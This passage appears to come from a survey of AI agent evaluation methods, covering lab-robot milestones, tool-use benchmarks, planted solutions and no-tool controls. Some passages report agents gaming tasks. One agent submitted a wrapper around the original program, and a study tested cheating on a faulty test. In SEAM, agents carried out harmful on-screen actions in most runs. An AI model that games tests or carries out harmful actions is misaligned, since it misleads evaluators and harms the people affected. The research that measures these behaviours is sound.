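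In SafeActBench, an agent that has the evidence often needs only one more software call, but a robot in a laboratory has much more left to do. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 35 science experiments in a simulated laboratory, such as measuring gravity with a pendulum or finding the concentration of an acid. The agent receives a goal but no procedure. It writes code that moves a robot arm, reads the instruments through three cameras and submits one result. The hidden quantities change each time, so it can't recall the answer from training.

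Six milestones divide each run. The weights below apply to the 30 experiments that ask for a particular quantity or configuration. The other five, which ask for the best design the agent can build, use slightly different milestones and weights.

| Milestone | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The robot acts on the apparatus | 10 |
| L2 | The apparatus is ready for a measurement | 10 |
| L3 | The agent takes a first valid reading | 10 |
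| L4 | The valid readings suffice for the result | 10 |
| L5 | The result is accurate and its evidence holds up | 30 |
| L6 | The robot has put the bench back in order | 30 |

A run must pass every earlier milestone to reach a later one, and reaching L6 counts as success. The points add up to a process score between 0 and 100. Over all 35 experiments, the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had a success rate of 41.4% and a process score of 64.4. GPT-6 Astra followed with a success rate of 35.7% and a process score of 62.5, while GLM-5.3-Flash never succeeded and scored 16.3.

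The process score ranks the agents much as the success rate does, but it combines early and late progress into one number. On the 30 experiments with these weights, an agent that always took enough readings but never got the right answer would score 40. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.0, although it succeeded in 10% of them. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra depth measurements and a motion planner, its success rate on these experiments rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, but its process score fell from 62.8 to 61.0. It must have reached some earlier milestones less often, but the score doesn't show which ones.

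The three strongest agents, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed each of the first four milestones in 81% to 100% of the runs that reached it. Their pass rates fell to 73% to 82% at L5 and 55% to 79% at L6. Of their failed runs, 49% to 56% ended after the agent had sufficient readings. The other four agents failed before that point in 60% to 90% of all their runs.

Strong agents sometimes collect good data and then misunderstand it, and a single misread digit can ruin the result. But the losses after L4 also include runs in which the agent found the right answer and then knocked over a part or put it back in the wrong place. Gao and colleagues traced each failed run to the earliest decisive error that the agent did not correct. Errors in handling the apparatus were the leading cause for every agent, at 62% to 80% of failed runs. Slightly inaccurate answers explained very few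 failures. Making the tolerances ten times wider raised average success only from 19.3% to 20.7%.

A milestone shows when a run failed but not why. One run may fail at the start because the gripper drops a weight, and another may fail at the end because the arm knocks over a lens, but both failures are handling errors.

To separate the causes, the researchers took over parts of the work in five experiments. The table gives success rates for three agents.

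| What the agent received | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The method and formulas | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools that carry out every operation it chooses | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The agents evidently knew how to run these experiments but couldn't handle the equipment. In a separate test without a laboratory, they received the instrument readings as text and computed the right answer in 96% to 100% of 27 experiments. The drop from 90% to 80% in the last row is odd. Gao and colleagues found that agents with a written method followed it without adapting to the bench, for example by reading a pointer before it stopped moving. But the drop may come from a single run, since the rate for each experiment is always 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests two runs each.

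To measure a late step, it is better to have the harness complete the early steps for every agent than to compare only the runs that reach the late step. All agents then attempt it on the same tasks.

### HumanoidToolBench: contact without success

In *HumanoidToolBench*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) had a simulated humanoid robot choose a tool from a table and use it. The suitable tool was a long stick for pushing a ball, a hook for pulling a ball closer or a hammer for breaking blocks of ice. Seven policies, which are models that turn camera images into movements, learned from about 3,000 human demonstrations. The benchmark recorded which objects the robot touched, whether it lifted the suitable tool and whether the tool reached its target.

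The table gives the share of episodes with each event for three of the policies. It covers tasks the robot could do standing still and tasks that required walking.

| Event | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched any object on offer | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Lifted the suitable tool | 44.2% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Tool touched its target | 22.3% | 79.8% | 88.2% |
| Succeeded | 2.8% | 36.0% | 52.8% |

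GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM usually brought the tool to its target, but about half of those episodes still failed. A hook, for example, can touch a ball without getting behind it. Jang and colleagues reviewed videos and attribute some of the failures to poor grips and badly angled tools.

The researchers conclude that weaker policies struggle to lift the right tool, while stronger ones often reach the target without completing the task. This describes where most episodes fail, but approximate step rates show that π0.5, the weaker policy, is also worse at the last step. Once the tool had touched its target, FastWAM succeeded about 60% of the time, GR00T N1.7 45% and π0.5 only 13%. Better lifting alone would therefore leave π0.5 far behind the other two.

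These step rates are approximate because the events aren't strictly nested. With GR00T N1.7, the robot touched the suitable tool before any other object in 87.3% of episodes but lifted it in 90.0%. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a step rate of 103%. The robot sometimes touched the wrong object first and then picked up the right one, so a correct first touch isn't required for a correct lift.

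The averages also hide large differences between tasks. FastWAM pushed the ball to its goal in 76% of episodes when it could stand still and in 9% when it had to walk. Jang and colleagues don't report contact with the target for each kind of task, but the averages imply that at least three fifths of FastWAM's failures after contact came from the walking tasks, even if the tool touched its target in every standing episode. The success rate for the last step therefore largely reflects how hard it is to use a tool while walking.

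### Why the weak step differs

The work that remains after each step probably explains much of the contrast between these benchmarks. In SafeActBench's single-action cases, finding all the evidence takes about six separate lookups on average, while the action is one call with clear arguments. In HumanoidToolBench, the camera shows the tools from the start, and most of the work is physical. EmbodiedLab requires both, and agents that become reliable at taking measurements then fail at a later milestone. Prompting agents to check more before acting might help in SafeActBench, but it would not improve FastWAM's grip on a hook.

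The same agent can also fail by answering too soon in one run and searching too long in another. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same web task from a point where both were in the same state. In some pairs, the agent answered in the failed run but kept searching in the successful one, and in others the reverse happened. When the two stronger agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, answered too soon, they had rarely skipped a search but sometimes hadn't fully inspected the results. OpenAI's agent also had failures in which it kept gathering evidence and refining its queries instead of answering.

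### What the agent had and what it relied on

Even a complete chain doesn't prove that the agent used the reading. The valve robot would pass every step even if it chose valve 4 because of a worn seal and not because of the reading it took there. Lin and colleagues state this limit for their own ledger, which records what information was available before an action but not which information the model relied on.

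HumanoidToolBench provides an example in which the first step is receiving an instruction rather than taking a reading. Jang and colleagues trained a version of GR00T N1.7 and placed it in a fixed scene with blocks of ice. It succeeded in 77% of episodes when told to pick a tool and break the blocks, and in 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today". The scene had always determined the task in training, so the policy did not need the words. With the original instruction, a chain that began with "the robot received the instruction" would have shown a first step rate of 100% and a conversion rate of 77%, although the instruction made no apparent contribution to the result.

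## Testing whether an agent takes in what it has found

To test whether an agent takes in decisive information, an evaluator can place some in its path and record separately whether the agent came across it and whether the agent acted on it. For the valve robot, the evaluator could put a note on the plant-room door giving the number of the leaking valve. If the camera shows the note legibly and the robot still takes readings at all six valves, the information reached the robot but made no visible difference to its behavior.

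### Complete solutions left in the agent's path

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) and AppWorld (everyday jobs, such as managing emails, done through simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the agent could get it through an extra command, described in the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

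A run counts as a discovery if the output of one of the agent's commands shows the planted solution. A folder listing that includes the file's name is enough. A run counts as an interaction if any of the agent's commands refers to the solution, for example to read or execute it. For each task, let *n* be the number of runs, *c* the number with a discovery and *i* the number with an interaction. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, then:

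**discovery@*k* = average over tasks of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)]**

**interaction@*k* = average over tasks of [1 − C(*n* − *i*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)]**

The fraction is the chance that *k* runs drawn from the *n* all lack the event, so each metric estimates the chance that the event happens at least once in *k* runs. Suppose an agent runs two tasks ten times each. It sees the solution in nine runs of the first task and opens it in two. It sees the solution in seven runs of the second task and never opens it. Discovery@1 is the average of 90% and 70%, or 80%, and interaction@1 is the average of 20% and 0%, or 10%. For interaction@5, the first task gives 1 − C(8, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 56 ÷ 252 = 78% and the second gives 0%, so the average is 39%. Discovery@5 is 100%, because neither task has five runs without a discovery.

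The table shows results for two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting and GLM-4.7. All figures are percentages of single runs.

| Benchmark and model | Saw the solution | Interacted with it | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
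| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |

The gap is widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.54% of runs but called the solution in 0.53%, consistent with 556 and 3 of 570 runs. Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is true of SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 interacted with the solution file in about 63% of the runs where it saw the file.

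Interacting with a file also doesn't prove that an agent used its contents. When prompted to find and execute a file containing the complete solution, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in 95% of runs but completed the task in only 81.7% of all runs. In at least 13% of runs, it interacted with the solution and still failed.

### What changes the interaction rate

Adding a file-editing tool to a plain command line lowered interaction on SWE-Bench. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4% in the SWE-agent harness and from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus, another harness. The researchers suggest that agents with an editor start editing straight away and look around less. They say removing the editor roughly doubles interaction, but that is true only of SWE-agent.

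The editor also made the agents more successful. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the unmodified tasks with the editor and 5.8% without it. A high interaction rate therefore does not always indicate a good set-up, although the paper claims that the configurations with the most interaction also perform best.

This claim fits the results from different prompts better. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction rate was 23.1% with a basic prompt, 29.3% with a request to explore first, and 37.1% with an instruction to investigate every file. Success on the unmodified tasks rose from 40.0% with the first prompt to 44.5% with the last. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table also come from the last prompt, so those agents often left the file alone even though they were told to investigate everything they found.

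When gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting was raised from low to high, interaction rose from 11.1% to 37.1% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench. On AppWorld, interaction stayed close to zero.

The researchers also fine-tuned a Cohere model, Command A Reasoning, on different sets of tasks. The version trained on AppWorld's own tasks called the planted solution in 3.7% of AppWorld runs, against 6.3% for a version trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. The AppWorld-trained version succeeded more often on a single try (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broader version was slightly ahead after ten tries. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on software bugs interacted with the solution more often than the broader version (21.5% against 14.8%), so training on the tested domain doesn't always reduce interaction. Three attempts to train agents to use unexpected information, including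 one that removed files partway through a run and later put them back, had no effect on interaction.

### Habit or a judgement about cheating

Engländer and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of "environmental curiosity", meaning that agents look for what they expect and don't register anything else. But an agent might leave a planted answer alone because using it seems like cheating. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) likewise classes answer files left in a task as leaks because they let an agent bypass the intended work.

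The researchers tested for deliberate avoidance by having GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery and sort the runs without an interaction into five categories. It put no runs in the category for suspecting a trap and at most 4.9% in the one for preferring to solve the task independently. On SWE-Bench, the agents never mentioned the solution in over 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, however, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 44.6% of them and moved on without giving a reason. No category covered the belief that the solution was off limits, and a model may also avoid a solution on principle without writing that down.

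The file names provide better evidence. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same rate as for solution.sh. An agent can't know that a README contains the answer until it opens the file, so it can't avoid the file for that reason. The model was also inconsistent from run to run, which a firm rule against cheating would not produce. It interacted with the solution at least once in ten tries on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and the published rates imply that on at least half of the tasks it did so in some runs but not in others.

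On Terminal-Bench, then, habit or inattention seems the better explanation. The case for this is weaker on AppWorld, where the help page described the command as the answer and no variant disguised it. The experiments with direct help don't settle the matter either. Asking gpt-oss-120b at the moment of discovery whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised interaction on Terminal-Bench from 37.1% to 53.3%. Telling it to execute the file raised interaction to 95%, but that instruction both draws attention to the file and gives permission to use it.

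Models also differ in how they treat shortcuts. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild a program from scratch, reports that in early unrestricted trials an agent occasionally submitted a wrapper around the original program. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks with a test that required a wrong result. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and they told the user about the faulty test in 238. Such models might notice a planted solution and report it without using it. Interaction@*k* would count that as ignoring the solution, so an evaluator should also record whether the agent mentions it to the user.

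### A hint that the agent may use

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by planting a hint that is plainly legitimate. In the valve task, the evaluator could put the same fact in the same place under two different headings.

| Sheet on the plant-room door | If the robot ignores it out of habit | If the robot avoids cheating |
|---|---|---|
| "Examiner's answer key: valve 4" | Takes readings everywhere | Takes readings everywhere |
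| "Night shift log: valve 4 hissing" | Takes readings everywhere | Goes to valve 4 first |

The two sheets should be equally easy to see, and the prompt should mention neither, because a pointer to the log would test whether the agent follows instructions. The hint should also save a lot of work or contain something the agent can't learn any other way. Otherwise an agent that can already do the task has little reason to use it. The evaluator also has to show that the model can recognise the hint's importance. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, did this by giving models the same radiology text with different instructions. GPT-4o reported a life-threatening finding nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule in the same text.

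*SEAM* (2026) comes close to testing a legitimate hint. It gives computer-use agents requests whose harm is apparent only from what is on the screen. When the fact that revealed the harm was in a record on the agent's route, agents reached it in every run but still carried out the harmful action in 62.7% of runs in one configuration and 39.2% in another. When the fact was in a separate email, agents almost never opened the email, and they carried out the harmful action in over 90% of runs. Using the fact would not have been cheating, so reluctance to cheat can't explain these failures. But using it meant abandoning the user's request, which agents may resist for other reasons.

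Agent skills are a cleaner example. A skill is a file of instructions that a developer installs for an agent. The agent sees a short description and decides whether to open the file. In a small test in *mimeo* (2026), agents opened an installed skill in 5 of 16 runs. The agents did about as well as in runs where the instructions were always in view, so they may not have needed the instructions.

Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger test, with 20,400 trials, in *Skill Roulette*. Each trial normally offers one relevant skill and three irrelevant ones, and the researchers vary the descriptions, the instructions and the number of skills. Before the main trials, the agent must open the relevant skill in all 60 attempts in a reference set-up, which puts the true rate above 95% with 95% confidence. This check is worth copying because it makes it unlikely that a later drop occurs because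 the skill never looked relevant. The study measures whether agents open the skill, so testing whether they use it would still require a skill whose contents change the right answer.

### Passages that agents find but don't read

Agents also leave ordinary, permitted information unread. A search tool often returns short snippets, so the agent has to make another call to read a full passage. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Some agents searched, received plausible snippets and answered without opening any passage.

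The 12,000 runs produced 3,807 wrong answers. In 46.5% of these, the only problem the researchers detected was too little reading. In 21.4%, the agent had read at least one relevant passage and still answered wrongly, and 11.2% showed both problems. One of the three question sets didn't fully label the relevant passages, which probably inflates the 46.5% figure.

Roh and Han then changed the harness to reject any answer until the agent had read at least one passage. At GPT-5 mini's minimal reasoning setting, this raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 percentage points on questions the model had answered without reading, and by 3.2 to 9.4 points across all questions. At the medium setting, where the model already read more, the rule brought no improvement and sometimes used up the agent's remaining steps.

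In another test, the harness added the top-ranked passage to the conversation without waiting for the agent to open it. Accuracy changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three question sets, well short of the gains from forced reading. The researchers favor the explanation that an agent makes better use of a passage it has chosen to open, but two simpler explanations are possible. When the harness forced a read, the agent chose the top-ranked passage only about half the time, so the two methods often supplied different text. The added passage also appeared as a message from the user, and the agent sometimes thanked the user and asked what to do next. In a smaller test that presented the passage as a tool result, the gain was 5.2 points, compared with 8.2 for forced reading, and the margins of error overlapped.

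More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to more reading. GPT-5 mini read more at a higher reasoning setting, but when Gemini 2.5 Flash could think before acting, the share of questions it answered without reading rose by between 5.7 and 42.6 percentage points, and it got fewer answers right. Requiring a finished product may also discourage reading. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), 96.9% of agents with no set task read the records available to them. When agents had to write a summary, they produced a document in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%.

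### Reading a different copy of the result

An agent that doesn't read a tool's main output may still have the right information from somewhere else. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a chemistry simulator. PHREEQC writes a long report, and the agent can also have it write selected values to a second file. When the harness saved the report to a file and returned only a table of contents, three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in about 10%.

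Instead, the GPT models usually read their own file, which contained the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options.

Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could rerun every simulation and check whether the agent's simulation produced the right value, whether the agent saw it, and whether it then answered correctly. They define closure as the share of runs with a correct answer among those in which the agent saw the value. They also tried two instructions to find out whether the problem was rounding or the choice of file. The results below are for GPT-5.2.

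| Instruction | Report unopened | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| Round correctly, don't cut off digits | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Answer from the report | 0.0% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

The rounding instruction didn't help, but naming the report stopped the agent from skipping it and removed nearly all the errors it made after seeing the value. In another test, the researchers paused GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run twice, once with the report in view and once with the table of contents in view. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the table of contents.

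GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% of runs, a problem that could not have been detected from accuracy alone. The table of contents had no detectable effect on its overall accuracy, apparently because its simulations produced the right value more often. Telling it to use the report raised its accuracy by about eight points. Skipping the report lowered accuracy here because the answer options differed in the last digit. The agent's own file would have been just as good for a question that needed only a rough value.

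### Asking the agent what it knows

Questioning an agent can reveal more about what it learned than checking logs of the files it opened. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built Task2Quiz, which questions agents after they play text adventure games. An agent first attempts tasks that should take it through most of the rooms. It then answers questions such as where the apple is, whether two rooms connect or which key fits a lock. Task2Quiz has 30 game worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

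The correct answers on the quiz depend on what each agent had a chance to learn. If the apple is in the kitchen and the agent never went there, the correct answer is "non-answerable". A program determines the correct answers from the game's data and the agent's log, so scoring needs no human or model judge. The scores below are for agents without an added memory system.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
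|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but had the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks is different from knowing the environment. They may be right, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast if weaker agents explore less. An agent that has seen little of the map faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable", and it can earn marks by giving that answer. The researchers found that models often earned marks this way on questions about directions and connections. Accuracy on the answerable questions alone would be a better measure of what an agent took in.

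An evaluator has to pair a question with a particular decision to tell whether an agent doesn't know something or knows it but doesn't act on it. For example, after the valve robot has taken a reading at every valve, the evaluator might ask it which valve is leaking.

| Robot's answer | It closed valve 4 | It closed another valve |
|---|---|---|
| Valve 4 | Knew, and acted correctly | Knew, but didn't act on it |
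| Another valve, or "don't know" | Guessed or used another clue | Didn't take in the reading, or lost it |

Task2Quiz reports totals for each model, so its results can't be used to sort individual failures like this. Also, if the readings are still in the model's input when it takes a quiz after the episode, the question may prompt it to look them up for the first time. A correct answer is then weak evidence of what the model had understood when it chose a valve.

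It is better to ask the agent whether its results are useful at the moment it decides what to do next, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the run. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, did this with agents whose search tool had stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it answered 114 of 284 questions correctly, but without this rule it answered only one of them. Being asked probably did not create the agents' judgements, because the open-weight models' own written reasoning agreed with their stated judgements at 87% to 96% of decision points.

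An agent can know what an experiment found and still fail to work out what that implies about the cause. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), agents ran experiments to find the fault in a simulated gene network. They obtained evidence that could distinguish the true fault from an alternative in 91% of the relevant sessions, but diagnosed only 30% of those correctly. The researchers then showed seven models the records of earlier sessions. When the models were given two possible faults and the result to expect from each in every experiment, they picked the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, they were right in only 51% to 74%. A quiz limited to what the experiments had found would have missed this weakness, so it should also test whether the agent can predict the result each possible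 cause would produce.

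## Removing the sensor or tool to see whether it was needed

An agent can read a tool's result without needing it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what material a glove in a photo was made of. The agent wrote and ran a short program that only displayed the original photo again, then answered correctly. A model without tools also got the answer right on its first try. The log of such a run shows a tool call followed by a correct answer, so every measure of whether the agent consulted its tools counts it as a good run.

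The most direct way to find out whether an agent needed a sensor or tool is to run a no-sensor control, in which the agent attempts the same tasks without it.

### How to run the control

The evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the sensor or tool, keeping the starting conditions and time limit the same, and compares the two results for each task. The prompt usually has to change too, because an agent told to use a missing detector may spend the episode looking for it.

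Different ways of removing a channel have different effects. Deleting the gas detector from the valve robot's list of actions also frees the steps the robot would have spent on readings. If the detector stays on the list but returns an empty response, the robot still spends those steps and may waste more retrying. For a camera that is always on, the evaluator can send black images, as SCOPER did with GPT-6 Astra.

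Each task then falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 100 valve tasks.

| | Right without the detector | Wrong without the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the detector | 24 | 38 (repaired) |
| Wrong with the detector | 6 (broken) | 32 |

The detector repaired 38 tasks and broke 6, perhaps because the robot ran out of time while taking readings. The summary figure is:

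**net gain = (tasks repaired − tasks broken) ÷ (all tasks)**

The net gain here is 32 points, the difference between the success rates of 62% and 30%. The numbers of repairs and breakages are worth reporting separately because the same net gain could come from 32 repairs and no breakages, or from 50 repairs and 18 breakages. In the second case, the tool would be worth fixing, or withholding on some tasks.

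If *n* is the number of tasks, the uncertainty of the net gain is:

**standard error = √[repaired + broken − (repaired − broken)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n***

For the valve robot, this is 5.8 points, so the true gain is probably between about 21 and 43 points.

Random variation also puts tasks in the "repaired" and "broken" cells. As Lee's Toolathlon data showed, a model can succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in the next with nothing changed. One can check for this by running the unchanged agent twice and building the same table from those two runs. If that table also has 9% "repaired" and 9% "broken", similar figures in the real comparison provide very little evidence about the tool.

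### Agents that solve mostly the same problems without tools

Guo and colleagues tested two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop or enlarge images or do calculations. They ran each agent with and without a prompt that forbade code, on 15 benchmarks covering photos, text in images, charts and visual mathematics. They also trained a separate model on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, but rewrote the examples to remove all tool calls, so the model could see the images but never learned to use tools.

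The table below compares each agent with its tool-free version on the questions where the agent called a tool. The last four columns are percentages.

| Agent | Questions with a call | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 28,144 | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Thyme | 804 | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The net gain from tools is −0.1 points for DeepEyesV2 and +0.5 for Thyme. The paper reports that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved, were also solved in at least one setting without them. This overlap is higher because a problem counts if either of two comparison models solved it. When DeepEyesV2 is compared only with its own tool-free version, the overlap is about 85%.

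The 96.0% for Thyme is little evidence about the value of tools, because Thyme called a tool on under 3% of all questions. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, it solved 756 problems with tools available, including about 150 that both comparison models failed. Thyme called a tool on just 8 MathVision problems, so tools can't explain most of the 150 successes that appear to depend on them. Across all the benchmarks, at most about 36 of its roughly 680 "tool-only" successes involved a call. The others must come from random variation or from the change of prompt.

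DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost every question, so its results are better evidence than Thyme's. But if Thyme's answers changed this much without any tool calls, many of DeepEyesV2's repairs and breakages may be random too. Guo and colleagues report that total scores moved by at most 1.3 points between repeated runs. This makes the net gain more credible, but many individual answers can change in both directions while the total barely changes.

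The average of −0.1 points also hides differences between benchmarks, since tools seem to help on some and hurt on another. They gave DeepEyesV2 a net gain of 8.4 points on TreeBench, which tests visual reasoning about detailed scenes, and 5.0 points on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but a net loss of 5.2 points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

### Separating the call from its result

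Taking away a tool removes both the information it returns and the step of writing the call. Guo and colleagues separated the two effects by editing DeepEyesV2's and Thyme's trajectories before the models gave their final answers. They kept the call but emptied the result in the format-only runs, and kept the result but deleted the call in the result-only runs. The table gives DeepEyesV2's accuracy in per cent on four of the benchmarks.

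| Benchmark | Full tool use | No tools | Format only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 80.2 |
| TreeBench | 41.5 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 34.1 |
| V* Bench | 82.2 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.6 | 48.0 | 40.2 |

On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 kept nearly all of its advantage when the tool returned nothing, so the gain seems to come from writing the code rather than running it. Writing code may lead the model to work through the question more carefully, or the model may do better in the format it trained on. On MathVerse, another set of visual mathematics problems, returning an empty result hurt performance as much as removing the tool, which suggests that the model relied on what the code returned.

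The result-only scores on ChartQA and MathVerse are lower than the scores with no tools. A number or image that appears without the code that produced it may lead the model to a wrong answer. That possibility is a good reason not to treat a result-only run as a pure measure of the information's value.

Guo and colleagues found that Thyme's result-only runs matched its original pattern of right and wrong answers slightly better than its format-only runs did. The difference is hard to interpret because both edits could affect only the few questions with a tool call.

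In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the performance a language model agent loses to the prompt format, the performance it loses by following the calling procedure, and the performance it gains from running the tool. When the questions contained distracting material, the gain was often smaller than the combined losses. A net gain near zero can therefore mean either that the tool doesn't help or that the losses from the format and calling procedure offset its benefit.

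### Tools that supply something new

A web search can return facts the model has never seen, whereas cropping a photo adds no new information. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness with nine tools, including web search, image search, depth estimation and a specialised model that locates objects. The harness raised the average scores of eight models across 22 benchmarks by 9.7 to 12.6 points compared with the same models without tools.

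For five of the models, the researchers also compared the results with and without the harness on each question. With GPT-6 Astra, the harness corrected 2,336 of 23,700 answers and made 700 right answers wrong. With the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, it corrected 4,649 of 24,410 and made 1,967 wrong. These counts imply net gains of 6.9 and 11.0 percentage points, slightly above the reported 6.2 and 10.1, probably because some benchmarks give partial credit.

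Zhou and colleagues then looked at the questions where the agent had tools but called none. If the gains come from tool use, the agent should score about the same on these questions with and without tools. The differences were between −1.8 and −0.2 points for four of the models and +1.8 for GPT-6 Astra, though the Astra figure rests on only 614 questions because that model nearly always called a tool. This check needs no further runs once the paired runs exist, and it would have exposed the problem with Thyme's 96.0%.

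The gains varied widely between tools. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the questions where it called each tool. The last column shows the gain on questions where it did not call that tool.

| Tool | Share of questions | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Gain | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webpage visit | 3% | 28.9 | 62.3 | +33.4 | +10.3 |
| Image search | 7% | 47.9 | 74.1 | +26.1 | +5.1 |
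| Text search | 7% | 49.7 | 69.2 | +19.5 | +8.3 |
| Zoom | 23% | 51.6 | 61.1 | +9.4 | +5.2 |
| Object location | 65% | 73.6 | 77.9 | +4.3 | +5.1 |
| Depth estimation | 8% | 65.2 | 68.8 | +3.5 | +4.6 |

The tools that fetch outside information stand out, and image search had a similar advantage in all five models. This helps explain why the two studies disagree. Both used V* Bench, which asks about small details in photos, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.2% on it with or without the harness.

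The gains in the table are still correlations, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The agent chose when to call each tool, and it could use other tools on the same questions. Depth estimation may look weak because the agent used it on hard spatial questions. To measure what depth estimation contributes, an evaluator would have to remove only that tool and rerun every question.

The last column also needs care. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper reports a gain of 14.3 points on the 54% of questions where the agent used the object locator, and a loss of 20.1 points elsewhere. Together these imply an overall loss of about 1.6 points, but the overall result was a 10.1-point gain. The "elsewhere" figure must cover only some of the remaining questions, perhaps those from certain benchmarks.

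Agents with tools usually use more compute per question, which could itself raise their scores. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-6 Luna reason for longer without tools, but the extra reasoning evidently did not make up for the lack of tools. The model averaged 48.0 without tools at its maximum reasoning setting, against 56.5 with the harness at the medium setting. Model costs per thousand questions were $3.17 without tools and $0.92 with the harness, excluding the cost of running the tools.

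The choice of harness matters as much as whether the model has tools. At the medium setting, GPT-6 Luna averaged 45.8 alone and 43.8 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Someone who tested only Codex might have concluded that tools don't help this model with images.

### Removing the choice of where to look

An evaluator can also leave the sensor in place and remove the agent's control over it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *VABench* with simulated robot arms that grasp, place and hand over objects. In the active condition, the model received one image at a time and could use part of its action budget to move the camera. In the passive condition, it received images from five fixed viewpoints at every step. Each model attempted the same 280 episodes in both conditions.

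| Model | Successes, active | Successes, passive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 161 (57.5%) | 78 (27.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 157 (56.1%) | 95 (33.9%) |
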